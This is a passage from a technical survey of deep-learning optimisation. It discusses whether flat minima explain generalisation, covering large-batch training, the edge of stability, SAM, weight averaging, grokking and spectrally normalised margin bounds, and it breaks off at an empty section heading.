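The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out images. Each remedy includes the ones to its left. The last network used small batches of 256, so its learning rate and number of epochs rose by smaller factors.

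| Network | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Ghost normalisation | More epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 83.95 | 86.15 | 86.4 | 88.20 |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.38 | 57.5 | 63.20 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 69.05 | 71.20 | 73.57 |

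The higher learning rate alone recovered between a sixth and three fifths of the lost accuracy, and all three remedies together recovered essentially all of it. Keskar and colleagues had also trained until the loss stopped improving, but Hoffer and colleagues found that continuing at a high learning rate helps even after the validation error has levelled off. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, after a gradual warm-up, avoids any loss of accuracy on ImageNet for batches of up to 8,192.

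These results show that large batches need not harm generalisation, but they don't show whether flatness matters. Hoffer and colleagues measured how far the weights moved, which grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, but they didn't measure how sharp the minima were. Their informal explanation assumes that flat minima generalise better and that the weights must move far to reach them.

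### The stability limit

The learning rate $\eta$ affects sharpness partly because gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for that learning rate. On a quadratic loss, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the steps diverge when $\lambda>2/\eta$.

For example, suppose a loss has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in another. The limit is then $\eta=2/20=0.1$. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement in the steep direction by −0.8, so it alternates in sign and shrinks to 11% of its original size after ten steps. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the displacement is 6.2 times as large. Gradient descent converges in the shallow direction at both rates, but at 0.11 the run as a whole diverges because of the steep direction.

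Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training usually reaches this limit. When they trained networks with the gradient of the full training set, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose to about $2/\eta$ and then hovered at or just above that value, a state they call the edge of stability. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the eigenvalue immediately began to rise again and reached the new limit.

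The effect is large in standard convolutional networks. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, closely approximating infinitely small steps, the largest eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay below the limit throughout. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is only 12.5, it needed 329 steps.

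With the cross-entropy loss, the eigenvalue usually drops at the end of training because the output margins grow. Cohen and colleagues also found less sharpening in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. They do not know why sharpening occurs, and they do not claim that the eigenvalue is connected to generalisation.

### Why training survives above the limit

A quadratic loss would diverge above the limit, but the loss of a network is not quadratic. The two-weight loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ shows how the oscillations can move the weights somewhere flatter. If $r=w_1w_2-1$ is the current error, one step of gradient descent changes the difference between the squared weights as follows:

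$$w_1'^2-w_2'^2=(1-4\eta^2r^2)\,(w_1^2-w_2^2).$$

Minima of this loss are flattest where the two weights are equal in size. Each step makes them more equal, and the effect is much larger when the error $r$ is large. At $\eta=0.1$, the difference shrinks by 4% when $r=1$ and by 0.0004% when $r=0.01$.

If the learning rate is below the limit, the error shrinks quickly and the weights settle at a nearby minimum, however unequal they are. Above the limit, the error oscillates and grows, which makes the weights more equal until they reach a minimum flat enough for the oscillations to fade. Even the flattest minimum has an eigenvalue of 4, so no minimum is stable at a learning rate above 0.5.

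Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, studied a similar two-weight model and emphasised that the steepest direction also turns. In the two-weight loss, it points almost entirely along the second weight at (10, 0.1) and equally along both at (1, 1). They observed such rotations in a fully connected network during unstable periods, and saw the directions turn back when they lowered the learning rate. The University of Oxford's 2026 announcement of the journal version, *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, presents the instabilities as a reason why networks generalise.

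Their experiments link the instabilities to test accuracy. They trained 120 small VGG networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent until training accuracy exceeded 99.99%. Test accuracy was about the same at all learning rates below the stability limit, rose sharply above it and fell at extreme rates. On the full dataset, increasing the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2 raised a VGG-19's test accuracy from 67.09% to 73.56%. A ResNet-20 trained on an augmented dataset ten times as large improved from 83.66% to 87.32%, and training diverged at 6.4.

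In a later version, *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, Wang and Roberts (2025) state that the instabilities improve generalisation by driving the weights toward flatter regions. Their 2024 results are less clear. When they kept the learning rate fixed and varied only the initial weights, sharpness could fail to distinguish better networks from worse ones. They call this evidence preliminary, but it tests sharpness more directly than a comparison across learning rates does.

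A high learning rate can also produce flatness without any learning. In some runs in *Flatland* (2026), the sharpness became stuck at $2/K$ within about 100 steps, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes this is 0.2, which is very flat, but training accuracy was no better than guessing.

### Gradient noise and the trace

The gradient noise from mini-batches also affects sharpness. With SGD, the largest eigenvalue does not settle at a fixed value. It is usually lower than with full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

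The simplest case is label noise, where each training step adds fresh random errors to the labels. In the two-weight example, the label 1 becomes $1+\varepsilon$, and the formula for the difference between the squared weights still holds with $r-\varepsilon$ in place of $r$. Because $r-\varepsilon$ stays nonzero even at a perfect fit, the weights keep getting closer in size until they reach the flattest minimum. With a learning rate of 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1, the difference between their squares halves within about 1,700 steps. Full-batch gradient descent without noise would stop at the first stable minimum it reached.

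The argument extends to larger networks. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, start from an earlier result that SGD with a low learning rate approximately minimises

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E\,\|\hat g\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat g$ is the gradient of one mini-batch. For a network with a single output $f$ and the loss $\frac12(f-y)^2$, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives each example a gradient of $-\varepsilon\nabla f$ at a perfect fit. The average of $\|\nabla f\|^2$ over the examples equals the trace of the Hessian there, so the penalty becomes

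$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

Higher learning rates and smaller batches push SGD more strongly toward minima where the Hessian of the loss has a low trace. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) prove in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that label noise leads SGD to a stationary point of the training loss plus a sharpness penalty. At high learning rates, this penalty weights large Hessian eigenvalues more heavily than small ones.

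Some experiments also support this. In *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023), SGD with label noise found solutions with much lower test loss on a matrix problem than SGD without it. In *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise* (2019), adding noise to large-batch training lowered the largest eigenvalue in every model tested, sometimes to about the small-batch level.

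### When noise leads to sharper minima

Xu and colleagues show that this preference for flatness depends on the kind of noise. If a network has several outputs and output $j$ has label noise of variance $\sigma_j^2$, the two quantities at a good fit are

$$\text{gradient noise}=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\mathbb E\|\nabla f_j\|^2,\qquad \mathrm{tr}(H)=\sum_j\mathbb E\|\nabla f_j\|^2 .$$

If all the variances are equal, minimising the noise also minimises the trace. If they differ, SGD can reduce the noise by making the noisy outputs less sensitive to the weights and the clean ones more sensitive, which may raise the trace.

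They solve this exactly for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLU. Consider a two-layer network that must copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. With equal noise on both outputs, their formula gives a trace of 8, the lowest possible. With noise of standard deviation 1 on one output and 10 on the other, the trace is 18.7. As the noise becomes more uneven, the solution can become arbitrarily sharp, although flatter perfect solutions exist.

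The final sharpness in this model doesn't depend on the initial weights. A network that starts flat becomes sharper during training and one that starts sharp becomes flatter, so neither trend shows that SGD generally increases or decreases sharpness.

Xu and colleagues also found that the minima of fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks became sharper as the label noise became more uneven. In the linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent. The theory assumes a low learning rate and does not explain the edge of stability. It also assumes that some label noise remains after training, whereas large convolutional networks can fit every training label. The result therefore refutes the claim that SGD always favours flat minima, but it does not predict how sharp an image classifier will be.

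### Lower sharpness without better accuracy

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) tested whether changes that lower the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian also improve test accuracy. Most of their experiments used a VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, with batches of 100 or 5,000. They trained every network to 99% training accuracy and averaged the results over several runs.

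| Change | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batch 100 | falls | rises |
| Higher learning rate, batch 5,000 | falls, staying near $2/\eta$ | levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised in proportion, small batches | falls | unchanged |
| Stronger SAM penalty, batch 5,000 | falls | level or slightly lower |
| Dropout rate above 0.2 (fully connected network, Fashion-MNIST) | falls | falls |
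| Batch normalisation added | about the same | lower at low learning rates, higher at high ones |

With batches of 100, the results fit the flatness explanation, and a stronger SAM penalty also improved accuracy. With batches of 5,000, the eigenvalue mostly reflected the learning rate. Raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.05 lowers the stability limit from 400 to 40. Some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar eigenvalues.

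In the experiment that raised both settings, Kaur and colleagues kept the ratio of batch size to learning rate fixed. For example, batches of 100 at a rate of 0.005 and batches of 500 at a rate of 0.025 both have a ratio of 20,000. Networks with the same ratio had similar accuracy, but the largest eigenvalue was lower at the higher rate. This would be expected if accuracy depended on gradient noise, whose penalty is proportional to $\eta/B$, and the eigenvalue followed the stability limit, which depends only on $\eta$. The trace might therefore still predict accuracy where the largest eigenvalue does not. Kaur and colleagues did not test this, and they limit their conclusion to the largest eigenvalue.

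The results also depend on batch normalisation. A ResNet-32 without it behaved like the VGG-11 in the experiments with SAM and with a fixed ratio. But when the VGG had batch normalisation, higher learning rates and SAM improved accuracy even with batches of 5,000. This may explain why Wang and Roberts, whose networks used ghost batch normalisation, found large gains from high learning rates without mini-batch noise.

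Regularisation can raise both the eigenvalue and test accuracy. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017), a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 had a larger eigenvalue when the batches were larger, as Keskar and colleagues' account predicts. However, the regularised networks tended to have larger eigenvalues than the unregularised ones and still generalised better.

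### The learning rate as a confounder

A higher learning rate lowers the limit on sharpness whether or not it improves test accuracy. It may also improve accuracy in ways that don't depend on sharpness, for example by moving the weights further from their starting point, as Hoffer and colleagues suggest, or through its interaction with batch normalisation.

This confounding is most severe for full-batch training at the edge of stability, where the largest eigenvalue is about $2/\eta$, so ranking networks by this eigenvalue reverses their ranking by learning rate. If higher rates happen to improve generalisation, sharpness will appear to predict the generalisation gap, and if they worsen it, flatter networks will appear to generalise worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also often correlates more strongly with the learning rate than with test error.

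The same caution applies to Kwon and colleagues' correlations among networks that differed only in learning rate. To isolate the effect of sharpness, an experiment must change it while holding the learning rate and batch size fixed.

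## Experiments that push training towards flat or sharp minima

If flatness causes good test accuracy, deliberately making a minimum flatter should raise accuracy, and making it sharper should lower it. Researchers have tried both, mostly with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

### One step of SAM

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the largest loss within a distance $\rho$ of them. An exact search for that loss at every update would take too long, so a single uphill step stands in for it. Each update uses one mini-batch and has four parts:

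1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current weights $w$.
2. Move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $w+\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient $g'$ there.
4. Go back to $w$ and take an ordinary training step with the new gradient, $w\leftarrow w-\eta g'$.

The uphill move depends on $w$, so the exact gradient also contains second derivatives. Foret and colleagues drop these terms, and test accuracy got worse when they kept them in an early experiment.

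The two-weight loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ shows what the detour does. Suppose training has almost settled at the sharp minimum (2, 0.5) and the weights are (2, 0.51). With $\rho=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$, one step looks like this:

| Quantity | Gradient descent | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Point where the gradient is computed | (2, 0.51) | (2.025, 0.607) |
| Gradient | (0.020, 0.080) | (0.278, 0.926) |
| New weights | (1.999, 0.506) | (1.986, 0.464) |
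| New loss | 0.0001 | 0.0063 |

The SAM step overshoots the minimum and raises the loss. But it also reduces the difference between the squares of the weights by 0.27%, compared with 0.0004% for gradient descent. Minima of this loss are flatter when that difference is smaller. Gradient descent stops moving along the valley once the error $w_1w_2-1$ reaches zero. SAM continues because it uses the gradient from a point up the slope, and at a low learning rate the difference keeps shrinking by a fraction of roughly $4\eta\rho^2$ per step. In this example it halves within about 250 steps.

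Kwon and colleagues built ASAM, a variant of SAM that lowers adaptive sharpness. It moves each weight uphill in proportion to $w_i^2g_i$ instead of $g_i$. In the example, this raises both weights by 7%. The gradient there points in the same direction as the ordinary one, so most of the drift towards equal weights disappears. ASAM should not favour equal weights, because adaptive sharpness is the same at every minimum of this loss. In a similar example with smaller weights, Kwon and colleagues showed that SAM with $\rho=0.05$ could fail to reach the valley, while ASAM settled near its starting point.

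### The gains in test accuracy

SAM computes two gradients per update, so Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs and kept the better result. The table gives test errors in per cent. The ImageNet figures are for 200 epochs of SAM and the better of 200 and 400 epochs of ordinary training.

| Network | Images | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, simple augmentation | CIFAR-10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
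| Wide ResNet, simple augmentation | CIFAR-100 | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| PyramidNet, heavy augmentation and regularisation | CIFAR-100 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 20.3 | 18.5 |

The PyramidNet result was a record for CIFAR-100 without extra data at the time. Kwon and colleagues found that ASAM was more accurate than SAM on all eight architectures they tried on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy was 75.79% with SGD, 76.39% with SAM and 76.63% with ASAM.

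Later results are less uniform. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and got 78.90% accuracy with SAM and 78.91% with SGD, which ran for twice as many epochs. With a wide ResNet, SAM was ahead by 1.7 percentage points.

The gains also vary when some training labels are wrong. All three teams trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with randomly changed labels, and SAM beat SGD in every case with 20% to 60% noise. With 80% noise, SAM raised test accuracy from 26.2% to 77.9% for Foret and colleagues and from 68.4% to 69.9% for Kwon and colleagues, but lowered it from 46.5% to 37.7% for Luo and colleagues. These differences may partly depend on when training stops. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, observed that with 60% noise SAM also begins to fit the wrong labels if training continues long enough, and test error then rises.

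### Why the size of the groups matters

SAM lowers sharpness, as Foret and colleagues showed by measuring the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a wide ResNet. It is less clear that this is why accuracy improves. One reason for doubt is that the improvement depends heavily on how many images share each uphill step.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared ordinary training with three ways of moving the weights before computing the gradient: a random move, an uphill move based on the full training set, and an uphill move based on a batch of 128 images. Only the last clearly improved test error. The PAC-Bayes bound used to justify SAM does not explain this result. The bound starts from random moves, and replacing them with worst-case moves only loosens it. Applying it to small batches would loosen it further, so the bound is loosest for the only method that clearly improved test error.

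Luo and colleagues measured the effect for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The smaller the group, the more separate uphill steps each update needs.

| Images per uphill step ($m$) | Test accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| full training set | 78.15% | not reported |
| 128 (ordinary SAM) | 78.90% | 13.6 |
| 64 | 79.35% | 26.4 |
| 32 | 80.02% | 49.9 |
| 16 | 80.47% | 92.2 |
| 8 | 80.72% | 175.5 |

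Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested and rejected two simple explanations for why small groups help. The first was that a single uphill step comes closer to the true worst case when the group is small. This is often true, and for one network with groups of 1,024, a single step found only about a tenth of the sharpness that 100 steps found. But training with ten uphill steps instead of one did not improve test error, and on CIFAR-10 it merely made a smaller radius work best. The second was that small groups help by making batch normalisation's averages noisier. But when they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which uses each image's own activations, groups of 4 still clearly beat groups of 256.

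They then analysed a diagonal linear network with more coefficients than examples, most of whose true coefficients are zero. At a perfect fit, every example has zero gradient, so SAM's uphill step does not move and SAM can stay at any perfect fit, flat or sharp. Any benefit must come from the path that training takes. In this model, small initial weights lead to solutions with a small sum of absolute coefficients, which suits the task, and large initial weights to solutions with a small sum of squares. SAM acts as if the initial weights had been smaller, typically by a factor of about

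$$e^{-\rho\int L\,dt}\ \text{ for } m=1,\qquad e^{-\frac{\rho}{n}\int L\,dt}\ \text{ for the full set of } n \text{ examples},$$

where the integral adds up the training loss over time. With 100 examples, the exponent is thus 100 times larger when each example gets its own uphill step. In their simulation, full-set SAM did about as well as gradient descent, and SAM with $m=1$ did much better.

Luo and colleagues attribute the effect to gradient noise. In their analysis of a simplified SAM, using groups of $m$ examples adds a penalty on the variance of single-example gradients, with a strength proportional to $1/m$. Full-set SAM lacks this penalty. They tested the explanation by starting networks at a deliberately bad minimum, from which SGD struggled to escape. With smaller groups, the variance fell faster and the networks escaped sooner. They also changed ordinary SAM so that examples with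 large gradients count for more in the uphill step. This raised accuracy from 78.90% to 79.31%, about the same as with groups of 64, and took 12% more time than ordinary SAM.

Near a minimum, the sum of absolute coefficients in one theory and the gradient variance in the other both amount to average-case sharpness, so both theories suggest that SAM helps by lowering it. However, random perturbations of the weights also penalise average-case sharpness, and they barely helped. One random perturbation per update may be too noisy a signal, but this is a guess.

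### Flatter networks that do worse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained networks to zero training error with and without SAM, using batch sizes of 128 and 1,024. They kept weight decay the same and measured m-sharpness with $m=128$ at many radii. At a given batch size, the SAM network was flatter and more accurate, as expected. This did not always hold across batch sizes. The network trained with SAM and large batches was flatter than the one trained with small batches and no SAM, but its test error was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. m-sharpness did not correctly rank all the networks by test error at any radius.

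This comparison is more informative than Dinh and colleagues' rescalings, because the weights were not changed after training. Small batches may still improve accuracy for some other reason, with flatness adding to the improvement. In that case, one cannot predict from sharpness alone which of two networks will do better, even when SAM has made one of them flatter. Wen and colleagues' theorems on two-layer networks allow for the same outcome, since some of the flattest networks that fit the training data perfectly only memorise it.

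### Late SAM and weight averaging

SAM seems to work by moving the weights to a better part of the valley that ordinary training has already found, rather than by steering training into a different valley early on. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by switching methods partway through training. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with SAM for up to the first 70% of the epochs and without it afterwards were no better than networks that never used it. Using SAM only for roughly the last 10% of training gave a significant improvement. There was no loss barrier on the straight line between the weights trained with and without this late SAM phase, so both lay in the same valley.

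Weight averaging exploits the same geometry without computing any uphill steps. Izmailov and colleagues introduced it as stochastic weight averaging in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018). After a period of normal training, the learning rate follows a schedule that keeps the weights moving. The method saves the weights at regular intervals, and the final network uses their mean:

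$$\bar w=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}w^{(k)} .$$

*Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) gives the usual intuition that SGD travels around the edges of a low-loss region and the mean lies near the centre. In the two-weight example, the points (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9) lie on opposite sides of the valley, with losses of 0.044 and 0.036, and their mean, (1, 1), has zero loss. So the averaged networks need not be good individually, but they do need to be close together, because the valley curves. The minima (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss, but their mean, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of 0.32.

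Izmailov and colleagues report that averaging weights gives much broader minima and better test accuracy with almost no extra computation. As with SAM, though, the gain in accuracy may not come from flatness. Averaging also removes the random fluctuations of the last few training steps, which could improve the network whether or not it ends up flatter.

### Holding training at sharp minima

The opposite experiment uses grokking, in which a network fits its training data, does badly on new data for a long time, and then starts to generalise. Because memorisation and generalisation happen at different times, researchers can see which other quantities change with each. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, an architecture from language modelling, on modular arithmetic. They tracked relative flatness, Petzka and colleagues'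 measure $\kappa$, which despite its name is large at sharp minima. It stayed high during memorisation and dropped steeply when generalisation began.

To find out whether the fall mattered, they prevented it. They subtracted $\lambda\kappa$ from the training loss, which rewards the network for staying sharp. For the last layer they computed the measure from

$$\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\,\big(1-\|p\|^2\big),$$

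averaged over the images, where $W$ holds the layer's weights, $\phi$ the activations entering it and $p$ the predicted probabilities. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs and removed the penalty after 200. Until then the network fitted the training images but validation accuracy was low. Afterwards it rose quickly to the normal level, and $\kappa$ fell from 2,210 to 1.9. If the penalty stayed on throughout, validation accuracy ended at about 60% instead of 78%. A transformer for images, trained on 100 ImageNet classes, reached 38% instead of 43%.

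So a network kept sharp by this measure did generalise late and less well. Whether sharpness was responsible is less clear, because the penalty also interferes with classification. The factor $1-\|p\|^2$ is zero when the network is certain and largest when it gives every class the same probability. The penalty therefore favours uncertain predictions, which cross-entropy discourages, a conflict that Han and colleagues discuss. To keep training stable, they fixed $\|\phi\|$ at 1 and limited $\|W\|$ to 50. With ten classes, $\kappa$ therefore cannot exceed $50^2\times0.9=2{,}250$. The penalty softens the probabilities before computing the measure, and if the reported 2,210 uses the same limits, these softened probabilities were almost uniform. The penalty kept the network from becoming confident, and that alone might have slowed its learning. The recovery also has a second cause, since Han and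 colleagues applied standard regularisation after removing the penalty.

Their comparison experiment raises another doubt. Neural collapse is the tendency of activations in the last inner layer to cluster tightly by class. Han and colleagues penalised this clustering in the same way, found no loss of accuracy, and concluded that collapse is unnecessary. But when they made the penalty ten times stronger, training became unstable and validation accuracy stayed below 60%, while training accuracy approached 100%. A strong enough penalty can evidently do this kind of damage whatever it targets. According to *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025), the clustering score used by Han and colleagues also mixes several properties, and the one that matters is the spread within each class.

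### Flat networks that still memorise

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, ran the complementary test on modular addition, using SAM to push memorising transformers towards flatter minima. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, whatever the radius. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised. The table shows averages over five runs for one network trained on addition modulo 113.

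| Training | Runs that generalised | Validation accuracy | $\kappa$ | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | 31% | 48.0 | 0.0021 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.01$ | 0 of 5 | 31% | 8.8 | 0.0007 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 9.2 | 0.055 |

The SAM networks were about as flat as those with weight decay by Han and colleagues' measure, $\kappa$, although $\kappa$ varied a lot between runs. They were about 80 times flatter by the largest eigenvalue. Low sharpness was not enough to end the memorising phase.

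Harwani objects that $\kappa$ changes with the network's confidence even when its answers stay the same. For the cat picture with logits 4, 1 and 0, doubling the last layer's weights lowers $\kappa$ to less than a fifth of its value. The same objection applies to the largest eigenvalue, because without weight decay the logits can keep growing. The 80-fold difference may therefore reflect the networks' confidence more than how they solve the task.

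SAM did help once weight decay was present, and networks then generalised in as little as a quarter of the epochs. Harwani attributes this to SAM having a lower stability limit than gradient descent. For a simplified SAM whose uphill step is $\gamma$ times the gradient, each update multiplies the displacement from a minimum by $1-\eta\lambda(1+\gamma\lambda)$ instead of $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, gradient descent can stay at minima with curvature up to 20, but SAM only up to 12.4. Gradient descent could therefore stay at a memorising solution with curvature between these limits, but SAM could not. In a two-layer model, Harwani shows that such solutions exist and that memorising and generalising networks can have the same trace, though the generalising one has smaller weights if there are enough examples.

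These results come from small transformers on an artificial task. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, Harwani found that SAM with weight decay also reached 75% validation accuracy sooner, but did not try to separate the causes, because too many things in image training can produce generalisation.

### What an intervention on sharpness can establish

Only rescaling the weights changes ordinary sharpness directly and leaves everything else alone, and it has no effect on accuracy. The other experiments change the training procedure. SAM alters every gradient, averaging removes noise, and Han and colleagues' penalty suppresses confidence. A change in accuracy therefore shows that the procedure matters. To credit flatness, one would want networks made equally flat by different procedures to be equally accurate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's large-batch SAM networks fail that test.

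Lowering sharpness without improving generalisation can show that flatness is not sufficient, at least for the measure and networks tested, and Harwani's runs show this for modular addition. Han and colleagues make the weaker claim that relative flatness is potentially necessary. They point out that making minima flatter than SGD already does brings little benefit, as one would expect if ordinary training usually meets the condition. But a necessary condition should have no exceptions, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that data augmentation raised the accuracy of some CIFAR networks by more than 15 points while their relative flatness measure, which is higher for sharper minima, rose about a hundredfold.

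## Normalised margins and the bounds built on them

The margin account began with linear classifiers, which label an input $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$. If $w$ has length 1, the margin of an example with label $y=\pm1$ is $y\,(w\cdot x)$, its signed distance from the boundary. According to Bartlett and colleagues, Vapnik introduced large-margin linear classifiers in 1982, and the first rigorous bounds on their test error followed in 1998.

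### Why a wide margin limits what a linear classifier can fit

Suppose that linear classifiers can fit every possible labelling of $n$ inputs with a margin of at least $\gamma$, and that no input is longer than $B$. For any one labelling, adding up the $n$ margins gives

$$n\gamma\le w\cdot\sum_i y_ix_i\le\Big\|\sum_i y_ix_i\Big\| .$$

If the labels are random, the squared length of this sum is on average $\sum_i\|x_i\|^2$, because the cross terms average to zero. This is at most $nB^2$, so for at least one labelling the sum is no longer than $B\sqrt n$. Therefore $n\gamma\le B\sqrt n$, or

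$$n\le\left(\frac B\gamma\right)^2 .$$

If inputs have length 1 and the margin must be at least 0.1, linear classifiers can fit every labelling of at most 100 inputs, however many weights they have. Without the margin requirement, linear classifiers with 3,072 weights can fit every labelling of 3,072 linearly independent inputs.

The same calculation gives a bound on test error. If one counts every training example with a margin below $\gamma$ as a mistake, the test error exceeds this stricter training error by at most about

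$$\frac{2\,\|w\|\,B}{\gamma\sqrt n},$$

plus a small term for chance. For 50,000 examples and a margin of a tenth of $B$, with $\|w\|=1$, this is 0.09. The number of weights does not appear, which made margins attractive as an explanation for large networks.

### Dividing the margin by the size of the weights

In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output margin by $2^L$ without changing any prediction. With five layers, a margin of 3 becomes 96. To compare the margins of different networks, one therefore has to divide each margin by some measure of the size of the weights.

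Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use two versions. If $q_{\min}$ is the smallest output margin on the training set, they are

$$\frac{q_{\min}}{\|\theta\|^L}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{q_{\min}}{\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $W_l$ for the weights of layer $l$. The Frobenius norm $\|W_l\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in $W_l$. A two-weight network with output $w_1w_2$ shows how the two normalisations differ. Its output is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Dividing by $\|\theta\|^L$ gives 0.5 at the first point and about 0.01 at the second, while the Frobenius-normalised margin, which divides by the product of the layer norms, is 1 at both.

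The spectrally normalised margin uses the spectral norm $\|W_l\|_\sigma$, the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. The Frobenius norm can be much larger than the spectral norm. A 100×100 identity matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 1, so over five such layers the products are 100,000 and 1.

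For a convolutional layer, the relevant matrix is a very large one that describes the effect of the filters on the whole image. Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, estimate its spectral norm either by power iteration or by a quick upper bound computed from the sum of the absolute values in the filters, which is looser but easier to apply to ResNets. They include batch normalisation by multiplying each filter by the scale that the normalisation applies to its output. In a ResNet block, they add the norm of the shortcut to the product of the norms along the main path.

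### The spectral bound

Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound that holds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every margin $\gamma>0$ and every setting of the weights at once:

$$\text{test error}\le\hat R_\gamma+\tilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|\,R}{\gamma\,n}\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right),$$

$$R=\left(\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\|W_l^\top-M_l^\top\|_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\|W_l\|_\sigma^{2/3}}\right)^{3/2}.$$

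The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The other quantities are:

- $\hat R_\gamma$ is at most the share of training examples with an output margin of $\gamma$ or less. A larger $\gamma$ raises this term and lowers the next one.
- $\|X\|$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. If they all have length $B$, it equals $B\sqrt n$, and the main term shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, as in the linear case.
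- The product of spectral norms bounds the Lipschitz constant. ReLU adds nothing to it, because it never increases the difference between two numbers.
- The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ takes the length of the weight vector entering each unit and adds these lengths up. Its ratio to the spectral norm is larger when a layer uses many units in different ways.
- $M_l$ is a reference matrix chosen in advance. Zero is a simple choice for AlexNet, and the identity suits a ResNet, whose shortcuts pass the input on unchanged.
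- $W$, without a subscript, is the size of the largest layer. It enters only through its logarithm.

The proof works by counting how many networks are needed to approximate every network in the family on the training inputs. Each later layer can multiply an approximation error by at most that layer's spectral norm, so the bound contains the product of the spectral norms. Bartlett and colleagues also show that the Rademacher complexity of networks with a limited product of spectral norms grows in proportion to that limit. A better proof might therefore shrink the factor with the sum, but it cannot remove the product without restricting the family of networks in some other way.

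$R$ can be large even when every weight matrix is the identity. For five layers of width 100, the product of spectral norms is 1, but the other factor is $(5\cdot100^{2/3})^{3/2}\approx1{,}118$ when the reference matrices are zero. With 50,000 inputs of length $B$ and a generous margin of $\gamma=B$, the main term of the bound is then about 5, even without the constants and logarithms. If the reference matrices are the identity instead, the main term is zero.

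### The AlexNet experiment

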